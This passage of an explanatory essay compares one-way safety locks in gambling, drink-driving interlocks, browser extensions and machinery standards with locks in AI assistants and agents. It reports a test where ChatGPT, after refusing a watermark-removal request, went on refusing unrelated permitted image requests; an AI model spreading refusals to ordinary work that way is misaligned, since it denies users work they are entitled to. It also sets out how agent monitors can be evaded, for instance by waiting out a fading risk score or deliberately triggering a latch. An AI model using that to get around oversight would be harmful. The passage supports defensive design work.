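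People who regret registering also have no legitimate option but to wait. In the Swedish regulator's data, 41 percent of those who answered a question about timing had spent a day or less thinking about self-exclusion before they registered. Around 30 people wrote in their reason for registering, and the most common was that they had done it by mistake. Some British registrants asked for a short period after signing up in which they could still withdraw, in case they had registered in haste or while drunk. Such a period would correct some mistaken registrations, but it would also give people in the middle of a relapse a way out.

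### A lock on the car

An alcohol interlock estimates a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample and lets the engine start only if the result is below a set limit. It also requires further samples during the journey, as *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains. Some owners install one voluntarily, but most of the research concerns people convicted of drunk driving, for whom the device is a condition of driving or an alternative to losing their licence. These drivers are more like the employee whose company imposed a ban than the one who chose a ban.

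Alcohol interlocks reduce reoffending by about 64 percent while they are on the car, according to two meta-analyses cited in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*. All but one evaluation found that the benefit did not last after the device was removed. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* gives a range of 50 to 90 percent while the device is fitted, and also reports that the risk afterwards returns to that of offenders who never had one.

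One possible reason for the difference from self-excluded gamblers is that an interlock only stops people from driving one particular car after drinking, and doesn't require them to drink less. A driver who spends a year taking taxis after drinking may have formed a new habit, or may have put up with the taxis until the device came off. The device's records help to tell these drivers apart, because the more often it had prevented someone from starting the car, the more likely that person was to reoffend after its removal. This suggests that someone who keeps testing a lock is probably not ready to have it lifted, even if it has held every time.

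The interlock controls only the car it is installed in, so the driver can borrow another. Its log covers only that car, so it cannot show how often this happens. Reoffending figures are based on new arrests, so they include drivers caught in a friend's car but miss those the police never stop. *Using Rural–Urban Continuum Codes (RUCCS) to Examine Alcohol-Related Motor Vehicle Crash Injury* notes that New York requires convicted drivers to install an interlock on every vehicle they own or operate. This covers a driver's second car, but a friend's car is unlikely to have a device in it.

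Many offenders avoid the interlock by never having it installed. When they can choose between an interlock and a short licence suspension, only 10 to 20 percent choose the interlock. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* concludes that most apparently prefer to drive while suspended. A suspension is the stricter rule because it forbids all driving, but nothing in the car enforces it. More offenders accept an interlock when the alternative is harder to ignore, such as house arrest with electronic monitoring.

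### Loosening the rule one visit at a time

HabitLab is a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Depending on how strict a setting the user chooses, it may show a timer, hide the news feed until the user asks for it, or close the page after a countdown. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) studied how users changed this setting over time.

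When 8,372 people installed the HabitLab extension and chose an intervention level, "easy" was the most popular choice and "no intervention" the least popular. HabitLab then prompted them to choose again when they visited the sites they wanted to avoid. Among the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times, many began by trying different levels, but by the 200th answer 73 percent chose no intervention. This figure excludes people who had already uninstalled the extension.

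In a later experiment with 644 users, the HabitLab extension also let people apply their choice for an hour, a day or a week, or be prompted again on the next visit. They most often chose no intervention and asked for the prompt again next time. Someone who had abandoned the goal would have had good reason to choose a week and avoid the interruptions. But once users had settled into choosing no intervention, they rarely chose anything else.

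Kovacs and colleagues suggest that asking again lets people treat each lapse as an exception and keep believing they will return to the stricter setting. They also consider that some users may value the question as a reminder. If so, the reminder had little effect, since visits were no shorter when the question appeared. Loosening a setting is not always a failure of self-control. Someone may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and no longer need it, or may have found that the interventions distracted more than they helped.

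By contrast, most people in the phone trial by Allcott and colleagues kept using their limits. The two studies differ in many ways, including length and recruitment, but the overnight delay before a phone limit changed probably explains some of the difference in results. HabitLab asked people to choose just as they wanted to open Facebook, which is the worst time to ask according to the present-bias model, and it applied their answer at once.

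Asking too often also drove people away. In an experiment with 1,108 users, those who saw the question on a quarter of their visits were about 22 percent less likely to leave at any given time than those who saw it on every visit. Users who never saw it did not stay significantly longer than those who saw it every time. Occasionally offering a chance to adjust a lock may therefore keep people from removing it, but offering to lift it on every visit gives them many chances to give in and another reason to uninstall it.

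### Whether an evaded lock still reduces harm

*Self-exclusion from gambling* argues that self-exclusion registers cannot significantly reduce gambling harm in a population while they don't cover a substantial part of the market and enforcement is patchy. It cites a study in which only 13 percent of gamblers under a lifetime exclusion abstained completely over an average of about six years.

Complete abstinence is a demanding standard for a lock. A lock is useful if it reduces total harm, including any harm that moves elsewhere, and the share of people who evade it is not enough to show whether it does. Suppose 100 people register for a gambling lock. Ten of them lose 1,000 a month each and the other 90 lose 50 each. Forty people evade the lock and the rest stop gambling.

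| Situation | Total monthly loss |
|---|---|
| No lock | 14,500 |
| 4 heavy and 36 light gamblers evade it | 5,800 |
| All 10 heavy gamblers and 30 light ones evade it | 11,500 |
| The same people evade it and lose 30 percent more elsewhere | 14,950 |

With the same evasion rate, the lock can remove 60 percent of the losses or make them slightly worse.

Real evasion more closely resembles the lower half of the table. Among the self-excluded Swedes in Håkansson and Komzia's survey, 89 percent of those who had gambled anyway had moderate or severe gambling problems, compared with 69 percent of those who had not. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that patients who gambled despite Spelpaus more often had other psychiatric conditions. The sites people turn to can also be worse. The woman with two months left on her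 exclusion described sites that miscalculated her winnings and made it hard to withdraw them.

Two kinds of gambling study come close to measuring a person's total gambling, but each misses something important. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared people who excluded themselves from one poker website over seven years with similar customers who did not. Exclusion reduced gambling in the long term, but among the heaviest gamblers it reduced only time spent, not money. Because the data came from one website, any play that moved to a competitor would look like a reduction.

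Clifford and colleagues did ask about gambling elsewhere. Of their respondents, 82 percent had stopped or cut down on British sites, and only 32 people said they gambled less there but more elsewhere. This suggests that most people did not just move their gambling. But the survey had no comparison group, and it followed lockdowns that had closed betting shops. People also tend to register when things are going badly, and some would have improved anyway. In the poker study, the heaviest gamblers who did not exclude themselves also cut down. Together, the two studies make it likely that self-exclusion reduces total gambling for many people, but its effect on the heaviest gamblers is much less certain.

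HabitLab offers a cleaner comparison over a shorter time. The software randomly picked an intervention, or none, for each visit to Facebook. Across about 14 million visits, the median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 seconds with a hard one, about a third less. That figure doesn't show whether people then opened another site or came back to Facebook sooner. Visits also stay shorter only while users keep the hard setting, and most long-term users did not keep it.

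Studies of interlock laws come closest to measuring total harm, because they count fatal crashes in any car, including those without an interlock. The review *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes two American studies. Kaufman and colleagues found that laws requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving were associated with 15 percent fewer alcohol-related deaths, or 0.8 fewer per 100,000 people (confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). Teoh and colleagues found 26 percent fewer drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes in states with such laws than in states with no interlock law, and 9 percent fewer in states where the laws covered only repeat offenders.

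Interlocks may not explain the whole drop in crashes. The laws directly bind only people with a conviction, and by one estimate only about 20 percent of offenders had an interlock in 2013, yet the studies counted crashes by all drivers. States that pass such laws may also police drunk driving more strictly. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, an assessment of earlier evidence, rated interlocks only "possibly beneficial" because the review it examined had a high risk of bias and too little evidence on crashes. Still, interlocks reduced rearrests substantially while they were fitted, even though drivers can avoid them by borrowing a car, and the later studies give no sign that deaths merely moved to other cars.

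Most drivers locked out of their cars have no second car ready when they want to leave the bar, but a gambler with a phone has hundreds of other sites, and someone using an AI assistant may have another one open in the next window. When an alternative is that easy to reach, its dangers matter as much as the strength of the lock. An employee who leaves the company's locked assistant for a private chatbot can still send an angry reply, and may paste a supplier's confidential terms into a service the company cannot see. The company could not detect this from its log, which would show only that its assistant had sent no mail.

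## How machinery standards keep interlocks from being defeated

A machine operator who tapes down a safety switch to finish a job is like an employee who takes a blocked email to a private chatbot. Engineers have been writing rules about this behavior since the 1990s, and over time they have put more of the blame for it on the machine. Many of these rules are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some cover how a machine stops and restarts, and others cover how to keep people from disabling the devices that stop it.

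### Stop, reset, start

Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop stays in effect after someone lets go of the button, until a person deliberately resets it by hand. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the 2015 edition, the reset must not itself restart the machine; restarting takes a separate command.

The machine has to stay stopped after someone presses the button because that person may be hurt, or may have run to help someone who is. In its revised standard, ISO (2006) made manual reset compulsory and required the button to latch mechanically when pressed. The button's position stores the stopped state, so a power cut can't erase it the way a reboot erases FreeBSD's current securelevel.

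A person has to do the reset because the control system can detect that the button has been released but not whether the danger is over. IDEC, which makes such buttons, quotes the rule as requiring "intentional human action", which means releasing the button itself.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, also covers stops that a safeguard triggers, for example when somebody opens a guard door. The designer's risk assessment determines whether a person must then confirm the restart with a manual reset. If the door is large enough to walk through, closing it doesn't show that the area is empty, since a colleague may have shut it with someone inside. A separate reset button gives somebody a reason to look first. The button must work only if all the safeguards are in working order, and pressing it must not set anything in motion, only let the control system accept a start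 command again.

Because reset and start are separate steps, a hasty reset doesn't start the machine. The steps also require different knowledge, since a technician may know that the fault is gone, but only the operator knows whether the workpiece is in position.

Machines can also start without a command, for example when power returns after an outage, and ISO 14118 covers how to prevent this. According to the manual for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, the emergency-stop software can keep a machine stopped both after the controller starts up and after someone releases the emergency-stop button, but the engineer has to plan and configure this. An AI agent that resumes sending its queued mail whenever its process restarts lacks this protection.

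ISO 13850 also requires designers to define each button's "span of control", which may be one section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines, and to make it recognizable at the button. Span of control is the same thing as a latch's scope, so a user who switches off outside mail in a chatbot should see, next to the switch, whether it covers this chat or the whole account.

### What counts as defeating an interlock

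An interlock keeps a machine's dangerous parts from running under certain conditions, usually while a guard is open. The machine can run again once the guard is closed, so an ordinary interlock is not a latch. Some designs also lock the guard until the danger has passed, so that nobody can reach a saw blade that is still spinning down.

The current edition of ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses an interlock, so that people use the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. An action is reasonably foreseeable if someone can do it by hand or with readily available objects. These include screws, needles, coins, adhesive tape, string, wire, spare switch parts, uncontrolled spare keys and any tool needed for the machine's normal use.

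This definition sets how much resistance is enough. An interlock has to withstand an operator with a coin and a screwdriver, but not a specialist with a week to work on it. A chatbot developer could set a similar minimum by listing the workarounds available to every user. The first would be starting a new chat, and a latch that can be bypassed that way would fail the machinery test however well its designer had protected the stored setting.

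### How often people defeat safeguards, and why

The best-known figures on bypassing come from German metalworking firms. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, reported two surveys for HVBG, then the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers for industry. In the first, 940 people estimated what share of the protective devices in their firms were out of action, permanently or at times. The average estimate was almost 37 percent. In-house safety specialists put the share at just under a third.

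These are opinions, although later publications often cite the 37 percent as a measurement. About 65 percent of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, who know the shop floor well but see a lot of its problems. When asked why people defeat safeguards, respondents most often mentioned time. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output together made up 43 percent of the answers.

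The second survey examined 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled in a questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or a worker pointed one out. The results show how people defeated safeguards but not how common this is, and they probably over-represent tampering that is easy to see. According to the full German report, which HVBG's successor DGUV publishes, defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58 percent dating from 1995 or later.

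Many operators had a practical reason for defeating safeguards. On about 30 to 40 percent of the machines where people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. When someone defeated a safeguard for a particular task, it stayed defeated after the machine returned to automatic running in 69 percent of cases, so an operator who wants a clear view of a tool for five minutes may leave the machine unprotected for months.

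The same figure means that most of these machines did have a safe way to do the work, and people still defeated the safeguard. A safe way is not enough if it is slower or more awkward than the forbidden one. The operators also saw little danger, rating the risk from the tampering at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Twenty-seven accidents had happened on the 202 machines, although the tampering was not necessarily the only cause.

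DGUV's research institute ran a broader survey between 2020 and 2022. In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people, most of them safety professionals, estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had safeguards out of action, 10 percent permanently and the rest temporarily. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37 percent, because the first survey covered protective devices in metalworking and the second covered machines in all industries. Comparing only wood and metal firms would be fairer, but the English version gives 39.6 percent for them, while the German original, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6 percent. Only the German figure would suggest a decline. Fifty-seven percent of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years.

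The newer survey also supports the idea that people defeat safeguards because they are inconvenient. About 45 percent of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, which an operator has to open and close. Only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV describes as less of a hindrance. The tasks respondents named most often were finding and clearing faults (63 percent), setting up (52 percent) and repairs (51 percent), all of which require someone to watch moving parts closely.

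Respondents at firms where managers had at least occasionally tolerated the defeat of safeguards also estimated that more machines were affected, 33 percent compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. According to the German version, 36.8 percent of the more tolerant firms had had an accident caused by defeat, about twice the share among the others. The same person supplied both answers for each firm, so respondents who were critical of management may also have given higher estimates of tampering. Still, it is plausible that operators stop respecting a safeguard when their supervisor ignores a taped-over switch.

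British evidence is similar, although the main study was small. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned interviews at small and medium-sized firms that use computer-controlled machine tools. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, by Procter, reports that the operators, supervisors and managers generally regarded defeating the guards as normal. They complained that they couldn't see the work properly, that large workpieces didn't fit behind the guards, and that stopping to clear metal shavings took time. Some people thought that designers installed interlocks mainly to protect themselves. Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial reason to blame poorly designed ones, but the German operators had similar complaints.

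Enforcement alone has not solved the problem. Dyson's *Machinery interlock standard changes* (2015) reports that, in HSE's experience, organizations that defeat interlocks tend to do so again. HSE served one engineering firm with improvement notices over ineffective interlocks in 2008 and wrote to it about similar problems in 2012. In 2015 an inspector found deliberately defeated interlocks on four of the firm's machines. Its fine and costs came to £14,939. *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, describes another British case, in which working guards would have limited the machine to 50 revolutions per minute, too slow to fling out pieces of metal.

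### Removing the reason first

The 1998 edition of ISO 14119 concentrated on the interlock device and did not address operators who had a good reason to get around it. Its European counterpart, which DGUV quotes, required designers to make interlocks that nobody could get around easily, meaning by hand or with a readily available object such as a coin.

An amendment, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), changed that. Its introduction cites research in some fields showing that operators often try to defeat interlocks, and attributes their ability to do so mainly to shortcomings in machine design. Designers could now omit special obstacles at the switch if they removed the foreseeable reason for defeating it, for example by adding operating modes that let people do every foreseeable task safely and efficiently. They could also build protection into the wider control system. If they still relied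 on the switch itself, the strength of the obstacles depended on how likely someone was to try to defeat it and how dangerous it would be if they succeeded.

The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), formally defined foreseeable defeat and added an annex for assessing the motive for defeating an interlock. The chapter on defeat was about minimizing "defeat possibilities" in 2013, but by 2024 it was titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", and the added obstacles came after the sections on system design and method.

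*Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), DGUV's guide for manufacturers, says designers should first remove the incentive to defeat an interlock, then make defeat harder, and then, where appropriate, make sure that the control system detects it. Designers start by listing everything people will do with the machine, including cleaning and fault-finding, and the guide recommends involving the future operators. A machine may need a setup mode in which parts move slowly and only while a trained person holds down a control. Designers must then make that mode hard to use for ordinary production, or operators could use it to get around the guard.

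The method for assessing motive comes from DGUV's research institute, which also offers it as a web application, *MaSeM*. An assessor who knows the machine lists its modes of operation, its protective devices and every task that people do inside each protected area. For each task, the assessor asks whether the mode permits it and whether a person can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the design is not safe enough. Finally, the assessor enters and grades what a person would gain by defeating the device, such as faster output or a better view, and *MaSeM* calculates the incentive.

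*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes a method with three possible results: the design is acceptable, the designer has to improve it, or there may be some benefit in working without the safeguard, in which case the designer should look for something more practical. The method does not predict whether anybody will defeat the device, because that also depends on stress and workplace culture, which a designer cannot know.

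The study therefore tested an extended version for machines already in use, with 72 possible incentives. Safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec plants and found that workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, mostly for reasons of productivity. The practitioners had picked main activities and ones where they thought bypassing was possible, so this is not a general rate. The study also did not measure whether removing an incentive reduced bypassing. The case for starting with motive rests on the reasons people give and on which devices they leave alone. No trial has compared otherwise identical machines with and without the incentive.

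### Obstacles for the motive that remains

Once the designer has reduced the motive to defeat an interlock, several kinds of obstacle can make it harder to do. One is to mount the switch where nobody can reach it while the guard is open, and to fasten it with rivets, glue or screws that turn only one way. Switch makers supply single-use screws, but DGUV notes that machine builders usually don't use them, so an operator can often unscrew the part that triggers the switch when the door closes.

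Another obstacle is coding, which makes a switch respond only to a matching part, such as a particular radio tag on the door. ISO 14119 defines three levels of coding: low (up to nine variants), medium (10 to 1,000) and high (more than 1,000). If a hall has 40 doors and only eight codes, about five doors share each code, and a spare tag from one can be used to bypass the switches on about four others. The 2024 edition adds that the device must actually evaluate the different codes, since they give no protection if the switch accepts any tag.

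Monitoring can catch an operator who gets past these obstacles. The 2007 amendment notes that the signal from a defeated interlock becomes static. If an operator has changed the workpiece forty times during a shift and the door switch has reported "closed" throughout, something is wrong. The control system can also require someone to open and close a guard at intervals to prove that the switch still responds. For guards that people rarely open, Dyson reports that the 2013 edition calls for this test every month at the highest performance level and every year at the next level down.

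Trapped keys make one action physically depend on another. To open a guard, the operator turns off the machine, which releases a key from the power switch. The same key opens the guard and stays trapped in its lock until someone closes the guard. Since the operator has only one key, the machine cannot run while the guard is open. A worker who enters the danger zone can also take along a "personnel key", and nobody can restart the machine until the worker brings it back. These protections depend on having no loose copies of the keys, so the 2024 edition includes sections on retaining and reproducing keys.

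From January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive, which already required guards to be hard to bypass. IBF Solutions, which sells machinery-safety software, quotes that requirement from the new law, along with another that control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Designers therefore have to consider hostile outsiders as well as hurried operators. They can't discourage an intruder on the factory network by giving operators a better view of the workpiece, so they have to rely on obstacles and detection. Designers of AI assistants have to do the same against someone who plants instructions in an email for the assistant to read.

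### A motive table for the office assistant

The method can be applied to the office assistant during the takeover. The company's lawyers have set a latch that stops it from sending mail outside the company, because they worry that it might send a confidential document nobody has checked. Employees may still write to clients from their own mail program. The easiest way around the latch is to paste the material into a private chatbot that can send mail, which takes two minutes per message. The figures are invented.

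| Mode of use | Does the company permit the task? | Can the employee do it with the latch set? | Time within the rule | Time around it | Motive to go around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Yes | Yes | No extra time | 2 minutes | None |
| Replying to a client | Yes | Yes, by copying text and attachments by hand | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Moderate |
| Urgent deadline: 20 letters in an hour | Yes | No | 120 minutes | 40 minutes | Strong |

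Drafting needs no change. Each client reply looks harmless on its own, but an employee who writes 15 a day would save an hour by bypassing the latch. The urgent deadline fails the second of DGUV's two questions because the employee can't meet it without breaking the rule. A machine designer would have to fix this before considering stronger switches.

Suppose the company adds a review page outside the chat. The assistant prepares each message there, and the employee spends a minute checking the final text, recipients and attachments before pressing send. The latch stays set because the assistant still cannot send anything itself.

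| Mode of use | Time within the rule | Time around it | Motive to go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | No extra time | 2 minutes | None |
| Replying to a client | 1 minute | 2 minutes | None |
| Urgent deadline: 20 letters in an hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | None for most letters |

The permitted route is now faster than the workaround in every mode, which matters because so many operators in the German cases had a safe way to work and ignored it. But if two of the 20 letters contain takeover documents that a lawyer must approve, and the lawyer needs half a day, the employee still has a reason to send those two through the private chatbot, and they are the letters the lawyers most wanted to stop. The company could put a lawyer on call for urgent approvals and reserve its strongest obstacles for these documents, for instance by preventing people from copying them into outside services.

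The review page needs to be designed as carefully as a machine's set-up mode. If the employee can approve all 20 letters with one click, they probably won't read them, and the page will give the company little protection, like a machine guard whose switch has been taped down. Showing one letter at a time slows careless approval but doesn't ensure that the employee reads each one.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

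A factory has one press, and its dangerous part is behind one guard. An operator who wants an unguarded press would have to buy one or spend those 12 minutes defeating the existing guard. By contrast, starting a new chat or another copy of an agent takes almost no time or money. The obstacles in ISO 14119 work because everyone who wants to reach the dangerous part has to get past them. The equivalent for an AI assistant is a point that every chat and copy must go through to send mail, such as the company's mail server.

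Defeating a machine's interlock also leaves evidence, such as tape on a switch or a signal that never changes. If a user gets around an AI system's one-way safety setting by moving to a new chat, the setting in the old chat shows no sign of it.

Operators who defeat a guard risk their own hands, and even they tend to underestimate the danger. An employee who sends a confidential document through a private chatbot mostly puts other people's interests at risk, and so has even less reason to hold back.

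The largest difference is that machinery standards assume the operator's motive is legitimate, such as finishing a part or clearing a fault, and that the danger is a side effect. A designer can therefore give operators a safer way to do what they want. This works for the employee with client letters to send, but not for the one who switched off outside mail in the morning to avoid sending an angry reply in the evening. That employee wants to send the message the latch is meant to stop, and a one-minute review page would make sending it easier. A delay, like the one in the phone trial, is more useful here than a faster permitted route. For each task in a motive table, the designer should therefore ask whether the company or the user would still want it done the next morning.

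## Deciding what sets the lock, how long it holds and who can release it

In the office example so far, a person has always set the latch. When monitoring software sets it instead, the latch makes each of the software's mistakes persist.

### How a small error rate locks many sessions

Suppose a detector checks every turn of a chat and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.5 percent of harmless turns. If the errors are independent, a harmless 100-turn session has about a 61 percent chance (0.995^100) of finishing without an alarm. A latch that sets on the first alarm would therefore lock about 39 percent of these sessions.

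If the same detector blocks only the request it has flagged, the user loses an average of half a turn in every 100. With the latch, the average loss is 21.5 turns, because a false alarm on turn 10, for example, also blocks the 90 turns after it.

Getting false locks down to 5 percent of sessions would take a detector with a tenth of the error rate. A wider scope makes false locks more likely. If the latch covers a whole account and the user takes 1,000 turns, the original detector will lock 99 percent of harmless accounts. Designers still have good reason to want the wider scope, because a lock on a single chat is easy to leave. The wider scope is safer when the user sets the latch with a switch, since no detector is involved. If a model has to infer from a sentence that the user wants a lock, it is acting as a detector again.

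Most of the people locked out would also be innocent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are harmful and the detector catches 90 of them. It also locks about 3,900 harmless sessions, so only about 2 percent of the locks are justified.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms before locking. A latch that sets on the third alarm locks only 1.4 percent of harmless 100-turn sessions, although it lets a real offender continue after the first two. This works only if the errors are scattered at random. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of turns from the 5 percent of users who do security research, and none from other users. The average error rate is still 0.5 percent, but the three-alarm rule locks 99.8 percent of the researchers' sessions.

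### A refusal that spread through a whole chat

A test of ChatGPT shows how such a lock can look to a user. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 chats by hand on 14 November 2025, when the website used the model GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a property photo with a watermark and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused to do this or to make a clean recreation of the room. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and a short program to calculate mortgage payments. The other ten chats were controls and contained only these five requests.

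After the watermark request, ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 requests for unrelated images, compared with none of 40 in the controls. It wrote the mortgage program in every chat, so the restriction affected only images. In 13 of the 30 chats, ChatGPT blamed the earlier requests for its refusals, and in four it suggested starting a new chat, which was the only remedy DeVilling found.

The cause is less clear than the effect because the control chats contained neither a photo nor a refusal, so either could be responsible. DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may have set a flag for the session, which would be a latch, or that its image filter may have checked each new request against the whole conversation, including the photo, which would not. The four images that got through came from four different chats, and in each of them ChatGPT later refused the coffee cup, the last image on the list. A filter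 that checks every request afresh explains this better than a simple flag does.

Refusals did not become rarer over about ten minutes, which DeVilling takes as a sign of a flag. But the photo stayed in the conversation throughout, so a filter that read the whole conversation would have behaved the same way. The timing data are also incomplete, because DeVilling did not record times systematically in the first 20 chats.

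Under either explanation, the lock worked poorly. Someone determined to misuse the image generator could get around it immediately by opening a new chat, while someone who didn't know to do this lost the function. A message saying that the restriction covered only that chat would have helped the second person and revealed very little to the first. The study covers one model on one day, and OpenAI has since released several newer models, so ChatGPT may no longer behave this way.

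### A risk score that can stop fading

Duration matters even more for an agent that works unsupervised through a queue of tasks for days. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, studied agents that, in each iteration, find a task, carry it out, check the result and save what they have learned. Common safeguards reset at the start of every iteration, but an attacker's progress, such as text planted in the agent's memory, carries over.

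Their system, LoopHarness, runs outside the agent's own harness and keeps a risk score from one iteration to the next:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢΞᵢ₋₁)

Ξᵢ (xi) is the score after iteration i, rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack found in that iteration, and γᵢ (gamma) is the share of the old score that carries over. The new score is the larger of rᵢ and the carried-over part of the old score. Weak evidence therefore does not accumulate, and ten iterations with evidence of 0.4 leave the score at 0.4.

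At first γ is below 1, so the score fades. Once LoopHarness finds a certain kind of violation, its latch sets γ to 1 for the rest of the session, so the score can no longer fall.

Only violations that a rule can decide are supposed to set γ to 1, such as a rejected task that returns without new approval, a task with a forged origin or an altered stored record. A high risk score alone never sets the latch. LoopHarness also excludes from the score how much damage an action could do and the checking model's uncertainty. Both can send a task to closer review. But deleting a customer's records is not a sign of an attack if the operator approved it, and uncertainty about one task is a poor reason to restrict later ones.

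This avoids much of the false-lock problem, because software can compare the dates of an approval and a rejection without guessing. But the list of violations also includes a "confirmed causal attack", meaning that injected text caused the agent's action. In *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which LoopHarness uses inside each iteration, a language model makes that diagnosis, so a model's mistake can still set the latch.

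### How long an attacker has to wait

LoopHarness holds back certain tasks while the score is at or above a threshold θ (theta). Suppose evidence of strength ρ (rho) arrives and nothing suspicious follows. After k quiet iterations, a fading score has shrunk to γᵏρ, and the gate reopens as soon as that is below θ. The number of iterations this takes is

k* = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.56 and then to 0.392, so the gate reopens after two quiet iterations.

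The wait is equally short whether the agent runs for ten iterations or ten thousand. Stronger evidence barely lengthens it, since the gate still reopens after two iterations at ρ = 1. Slower fading lengthens it more, to five iterations at γ = 0.9 and 47 at γ = 0.99, but an automated attacker can easily wait through 47 iterations. For weak evidence, fading is no better than forgetting at once. Evidence of 0.6 closes the gate, but the score falls to 0.42 after one quiet iteration and the gate reopens.

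Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the rule on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated jobs for agents that use tools. In each run they introduced one piece of evidence with a strength of 0.8. The agent then went through one, two or four quiet iterations before reaching a task that the gate should have held back. They counted the attack as successful if the agent carried out that task.

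| Rule for the old score | Attack success after 1 quiet iteration | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fade (γ = 0.7) | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fading score failed exactly where the formula predicts, but the numbers look more dramatic than they are. The held-back task was ordinary, and the agent completed it 95.5 to 97.5 percent of the time in matching runs without the evidence. "Attack success" in the first row is therefore the agent's normal completion rate with the gate open. The test confirms that the software follows the formula, but doesn't show that real attackers wait or that they leave evidence for the latch to hold.

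The evidence in this test was also of the kind that sets the latch. Wu and colleagues point out that even with the latch installed, an attacker who avoids the violations that set it faces only a score that fades over time. The choice of trigger therefore matters as much as the duration.

In a broader test of LoopHarness as a whole, attacks succeeded in 0.1 percent of 1,000 attack runs, compared with 88.4 to 97.6 percent for simpler systems. The agent still completed 96.9 percent of the target tasks in runs without attacks. But each of the five attack types centred on a violation that one part of LoopHarness checks for and that the simpler systems were mostly not built to catch. Wu and colleagues also ran the test only once, with one set of models, in simulators.

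When the researchers removed the governor, the component that turns the score into restrictions, they were surprised to find that the waiting attack succeeded 97 percent of the time, even though the latched score was still there. A stored latch does nothing unless some software reads it before the agent acts. In another comparison in the paper, adding a fading score to the inner defences made no difference, but that version also had no governor to act on the score, so the result is not evidence against fading.

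### A budget for irreversible actions

LoopHarness also limits how many suspicious irreversible actions an agent can complete. It counts a completed irreversible action, such as sending an email or transferring money, if the action breaks the authorization rules or comes with evidence of an attack. It doesn't count other approved actions, because a long day of normal work would then look the same as a runaway agent. When the count reaches a budget B, the loop stops and the matter goes to the operator.

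If an iteration can contain at most m irreversible actions, the number that break the rules cannot exceed B + m − 1. At the last check before the stop, the counter is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow. With a budget of B = 3 and m = 2 actions per iteration, the limit is four, however long the agent runs. The calculation doesn't rely on any model's judgement, so the limit holds even if an attacker has taken over the checking model. It holds only if every irreversible action passes through one gate and no restart or restored save lowers the counter.

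Some unwanted actions satisfy every written rule, so a checking model has to catch them. For example, a company might let its assistant email a client but not intend it to attach the takeover file. If the checking model catches at least a share δ (delta) of the iterations that contain such an action, and each catch stops the loop, the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ. With m = 2 and δ = 0.5, that adds four to the limit. Wu and colleagues do not have a value of δ for any real deployment.

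They stress that the budget works without a latch on the risk score. The counter never falls, so a used-up budget is itself a one-way setting, triggered by what the agent has done rather than what it might do. This probably causes fewer false locks, but it allows some harm first. A company might tolerate four small payments, but if one email with the takeover file does all the damage, the gate has to close before the agent sends it. The latch on the score can then keep the gate closed.

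### When nobody can lift the latch

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker whose only aim was to set the latch. Under this attack, LoopHarness never completed its full set of tasks, though it did so in every ordinary clean run. The simpler systems completed the full set in 90.7 to 100 percent of runs under the same attack. A run fails this measure if it misses a single task, so LoopHarness may have done some of its work. But an outsider who cannot steal anything from a latched agent can still keep it from finishing.

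None of these runs recorded a forced halt, the event that passes a problem to the operator, so an agent could apparently stay restricted without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues therefore call for an explicit release that is authenticated and specific in scope, rather than one triggered by the passage of time. They did not build or test such a release.

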